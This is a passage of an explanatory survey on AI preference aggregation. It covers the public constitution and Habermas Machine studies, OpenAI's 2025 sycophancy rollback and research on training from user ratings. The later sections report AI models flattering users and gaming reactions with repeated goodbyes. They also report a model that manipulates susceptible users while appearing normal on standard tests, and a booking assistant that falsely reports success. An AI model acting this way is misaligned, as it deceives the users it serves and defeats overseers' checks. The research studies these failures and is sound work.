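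The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people merged the statements independently and then agreed on a result, to limit any one editor's influence. But the researchers decided how many ideas to include and which ones counted as the same. They also set no rule for conflicts between principles, so the outcome in those cases depended on the model.

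*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is too strong for the two groups Polis identified, since either could block a principle, but it is more accurate for minorities divided between them. A minority making up just under 15% of each group could unanimously oppose a principle and still not stop it if everyone else supported it. The method also gives a group no way to secure a principle that only its members want.

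### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

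To measure bias, the researchers used questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checked whether the models relied on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, disability and race. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principles participants chose. The two models had similar abilities. The public model answered 72.3% of general-knowledge questions and 85.6% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model.

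Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, which means raters preferred it about 53% of the time. The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text calls it harmlessness.

The lower bias is encouraging, but public participation may not have caused it. The constitutions also differed in style, and a small team could have written a similar list of principles. On a test based on opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less like Americans' answers across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give political opinions more often.

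They also didn't ask the participants whether the model behaved as they wanted. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how closely such a model follows each principle in its constitution. Without that test, a principle can have both groups' support and still have little effect on the model.

### How the Habermas Machine finds a joint statement

The Habermas Machine combines people's reasons into a new proposal, which Polis doesn't do. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they reason together under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of five people in the UK.

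The members never talk to each other. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.

The system uses the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. This voting rule picks the option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. Near-copies of a draft can't change the outcome by splitting its support. The system repeats this process to produce several statements, and the members rank those themselves. They then criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for them to rank.

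This voting rule gives a minority no special protection. If three of the five people rank the same draft first, that draft wins however much the other two dislike it. The minority therefore depends on the drafts including its views and on majority members liking a balanced statement.

### The trials

The Habermas Machine experiments involved 5,734 people. Only 200 of them were a representative sample of the UK, and they took part in a virtual citizens' assembly that met for three one-hour sessions. Tessler and colleagues recruited most of the others through a crowdsourcing website. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) incorrectly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample.

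In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator, who was an ordinary participant with some training and the promise of a bonus. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The experiment doesn't show that the AI is better than a professional mediator, and neither the AI nor the human mediators could revise their statements after criticism.

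Elsewhere, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check that they weren't just choosing whichever statement they saw last, the researchers gave 50 new groups some later statements that took account of their criticisms and some that didn't. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of their criticisms.

Deliberation also changed people's views. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, rose by about 8 percentage points on average. It did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Agreement rose by a similar amount in the citizens' assembly.

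### Whether dissenting views kept their weight

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the group statements favoured the majority. They used a model that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "no" and "yes", then estimated how much weight each side had in the final statement. For example, if the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

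On average, minorities made up 29% of their groups. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms, so revision gave them more than their proportional share. But the measure is imprecise, because an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. It also ignores their reasons, so a statement could give the minority its full weight while leaving out its main argument.

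Outside judges found the AI's statements better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, but did not find them more likely to include the minority's view. The statements they judged were written without participants' criticisms, so they couldn't assess the step that gave dissenters extra weight.

People's opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move towards it more, which is some evidence that the statements did not simply pressure people into agreeing. But an agent that asked people what they wanted only after deliberation would find fewer dissenters than there were at the start, so it should keep people's answers from both before and after.

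### Criticisms and later work

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments can't show whether people worked through their differences or accepted a conveniently worded statement. People's own positions also shifted, which suggests that more than wording was involved, but well-written text can also persuade people without much reasoning on their part.

Another objection is to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce it. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can describe disagreement as well as agreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. But the system selects statements for their predicted appeal to the group, and this does not specifically favour preserving a disagreement that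 people would rather not read about.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge several limits that matter more for minorities. The system may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. If it guesses someone's ranking at random, that person has no real vote on which drafts the group sees. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the training data. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking them further questions when the system is unsure.

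They also acknowledge that the original system did nothing to ensure varied drafts beyond checking for exact duplicates. Community Alignment's method of asking a model for replies with diverse values might help, but the drafts would have to represent the views of this particular group.

The largest uncertainty is whether the method works for more than five people. Tessler and Evans's team warns that statements for large groups could become short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether a statement reflected 1,000 opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of 10, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. If people were assigned to tables at random, a 5% minority would be missing from about 60 tables and would have three or more members at only about one. Its views could disappear at the first stage.

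*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which some groups were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI. If those groups have distinctive views, their absence would bias the result before the AI writes a first draft. Taking part also takes time, and *Habermolt* (2026) tries to reduce the effort by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) suggests caution about such representatives. Shao gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, then let the agents discuss it. The human groups reached full consensus in 24% to 57% of cases, depending on choices such as how Shao counted people who said nothing. The AI groups agreed more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people had never posted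 a message, whereas the agents almost always did. In a version of the puzzle whose answer the models could not have memorised, agents using extended reasoning agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. The puzzle has one correct answer, unlike a dispute about values, but an organiser who relied on such agents could still mistake their readiness to agree for agreement among the people they represent.

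## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy update and learning from user ratings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too agreeable. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call such unwarranted agreement sycophancy.

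Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Training on such ratings changes the model's behaviour, and may also change who keeps using it and which replies they reward next. In adaptive sampling, an agent's choices can also bias its data, but people's preferences stay the same.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to ChatGPT's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the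 problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

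The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, even with more users, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal: whether people liked the replies in the short term.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. These users would be volunteers, so their approval might not show how a model affects everyone else.

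### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a large change in behaviour. In a simple case of their model, the language model originally agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its replies. The reward model scores every agreeing reply d points higher than every correction. After training, the share is

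new share = p × e^(kd) / (p × e^(kd) + 1 − p)

where k measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. With the Bradley–Terry formula and β = 1, d is then about 0.2. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time, it will agree 65% of the time when k is 10 and 93% when k is 20.

To prevent this, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies. The penalty, 0.2 points in the example, is just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level. The developer needs some way to recognise false beliefs, since penalising all agreement would also make the model less likely to agree with users who are right. The correction also doesn't reduce agreement with false beliefs below the original 20%.

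How much people really favour agreement depends on who they are and what the developer asks them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade replies in three public datasets. The grader had matched the majority of human labels on 92% of one set of test items. This table shows how the reply people chose compared with the one they rejected:

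| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the more agreeable reply still had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, though it had a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

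Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, a weak preference can still have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough, and none of the three datasets consists of thumbs ratings like those OpenAI used. The researchers also found that memory may play a role, since placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

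### People who rate more often

A model trained on ratings can also develop volume bias, which means it gives too much influence to people who rate often. If 90 users rate one reply each and 10 users rate ten replies each, the 10 frequent raters are 10% of the users but supply 100 of the 190 ratings, or 53%.

Now suppose that 8 of the 10 frequent raters and 27 of the other 90 users prefer an agreeable style, and that everyone always votes for the style they prefer. The agreeable style gets 107 of the 190 votes (56%), although only 35 of the 100 people prefer it.

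The developer can correct this by dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that person gave, so that everyone has the same total influence. Support for the agreeable style then falls to 35%. A developer who cares about the average conversation rather than the average person might want frequent users to count for more. That would justify weighting people by how much they use the chatbot, but not by how often they rate its responses.

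Weighting by person can't represent people who never rate. If the 100 raters come from a population of 10,000 users, and 20% of the other 9,900 prefer the agreeable style, true support is about 20%. Weighting by person lowers the estimate from 56% to 35%, which is still 15 points too high. To find the remaining error, the developer has to ask some of the people who don't normally rate which style they prefer.

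### Training on real users' reactions

Ratings can be very rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed in the weight that training had given to reactions:

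| Weight on reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still writing. Both versions trained on reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious loss for an agent that learns what people want by talking to them.

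Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data. But each version served everyone assigned to it, including people who never react. If Meta trained the next version on the new reactions without correcting for this, cheerful goodbyes would probably become even more common.

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues treat each message as independent when they calculate the margin of error. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true margin is wider. A variance about a fifth larger would make the 9.7% increase statistically insignificant.

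### A model that singles out susceptible users

The average rating can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to do it, while the others rated good advice highly. The model also received a short background for each user that hinted at whether the user depended on the chatbot or made their own decisions.

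Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave normally with everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest total reward, because only the susceptible users approved of being encouraged. The result held when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

If such a model gives harmful advice to every susceptible user and nobody else, the advice appears in 2% of conversations. A tester who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, probably because their questions didn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Comparing satisfaction between groups wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the susceptible users gave high ratings. Group-aware training has the same weakness if it treats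 those ratings as a measure of what is good for each group.

Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, though, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate test, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

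These experiments show that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does in practice. Williams and colleagues decided how the susceptible users would rate replies and gave the model clues about which users were susceptible.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a classifier to flag conversations that could lead people to believe something false, or to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

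Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's judgement or advice, which they often said they regretted. Users can therefore give a lower rating for harm they notice, but not for a false belief they still hold.

The researchers couldn't see how people would have rated a different reply, so they can't say that the potentially harmful behaviour caused the high ratings. They also tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't substantially increase or reduce the behaviour, so that reward model was less biased than one might expect from the raw ratings.

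Flagged conversations became more common over the year, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating. A developer who learns from ratings faces the same uncertainty after every update. Neither this study nor Meta's trial tested whether a deployed model had learned to treat susceptible people differently.

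### When an AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

An agent can also influence its future data by persuading people, who repeat its conclusions when it next asks for their views. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a population trying to estimate an unknown quantity.

Each person starts with one private clue, and all the clues are equally reliable. The best estimate is therefore the simple average of everyone's clues. People then repeatedly update their beliefs by listening to each other and to an AI:

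person's new belief = (1 − r) × average belief of the people they listen to + r × AI's output

AI's new output = ρ × AI's old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Here r is how much people rely on the AI, and ρ (rho) is how slowly the AI updates. The designer chooses how much weight each group's beliefs get in the AI's training data. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, but it may not be the best estimate.

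Suppose a population has a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. The best estimate would give the majority 80% of the influence on the final belief. Segregation, h, is how many times more likely two people are to be connected if they belong to the same group than if they don't. It gives the majority more than 80% of the influence, even without an AI, because minority members hear much more from the majority than majority members hear from the minority.

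A designer might try to correct this by giving the minority 60% of the training weight. The table applies the paper's formula to this case, with r = 0.1 for everyone and ρ = 0.5:

| Segregation (h) | Majority's influence without the AI | Majority's influence with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 78% |
| 20 | 93% | 70% |
| 100 | 94% | 53% |

When h is 1, there is no imbalance to correct, so the extra weight creates one. When h is 5, the two distortions nearly cancel. When h is 100, the groups hardly hear from each other directly, and the AI becomes the main link between them. The groups' influence on the final belief then moves towards the AI's weights of 40% and 60%, and the error in the majority's influence is almost twice as large as without the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs whenever the minority has more than half the training weight and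 both groups rely on the AI to the same, sufficiently small degree.

By the same formula, weights that match the groups' population shares can't overcorrect if both groups rely on the AI equally. In the example, these weights would reduce the majority's influence to 88% when h is 5 and to 83% when h is 100. But if the majority has more than about 94% of the training weight, the AI makes the estimate worse at any level of segregation. Volume bias can easily raise the majority's share above that level. In the hypothetical town, the majority supplied 98% of the data when its respondents completed more comparisons.

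Designers rarely know exactly how segregated a population is or how much each group relies on an AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves the estimate across all the conditions they consider. A fast AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of weights does improve the estimate across all those conditions.

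They also consider training a separate AI for each topic on the group with first-hand knowledge of it. This improves the estimate for every topic, whereas replacing the separate AIs with a single one makes the estimate worse for at least one topic. The result depends on the designer knowing which group is well informed, and on that group relying on the AI for its topic more than the other group does.

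These results are all theoretical, and they concern facts. Preferences may have no single right answer, and an agent that draws everyone towards one view can erase a minority's preferences even if it weights the groups correctly. To detect this, as with deliberation, designers need people's answers from before and after they use the agent. They also need the same answers from a similar group who don't use it, because preferences can change for other reasons.
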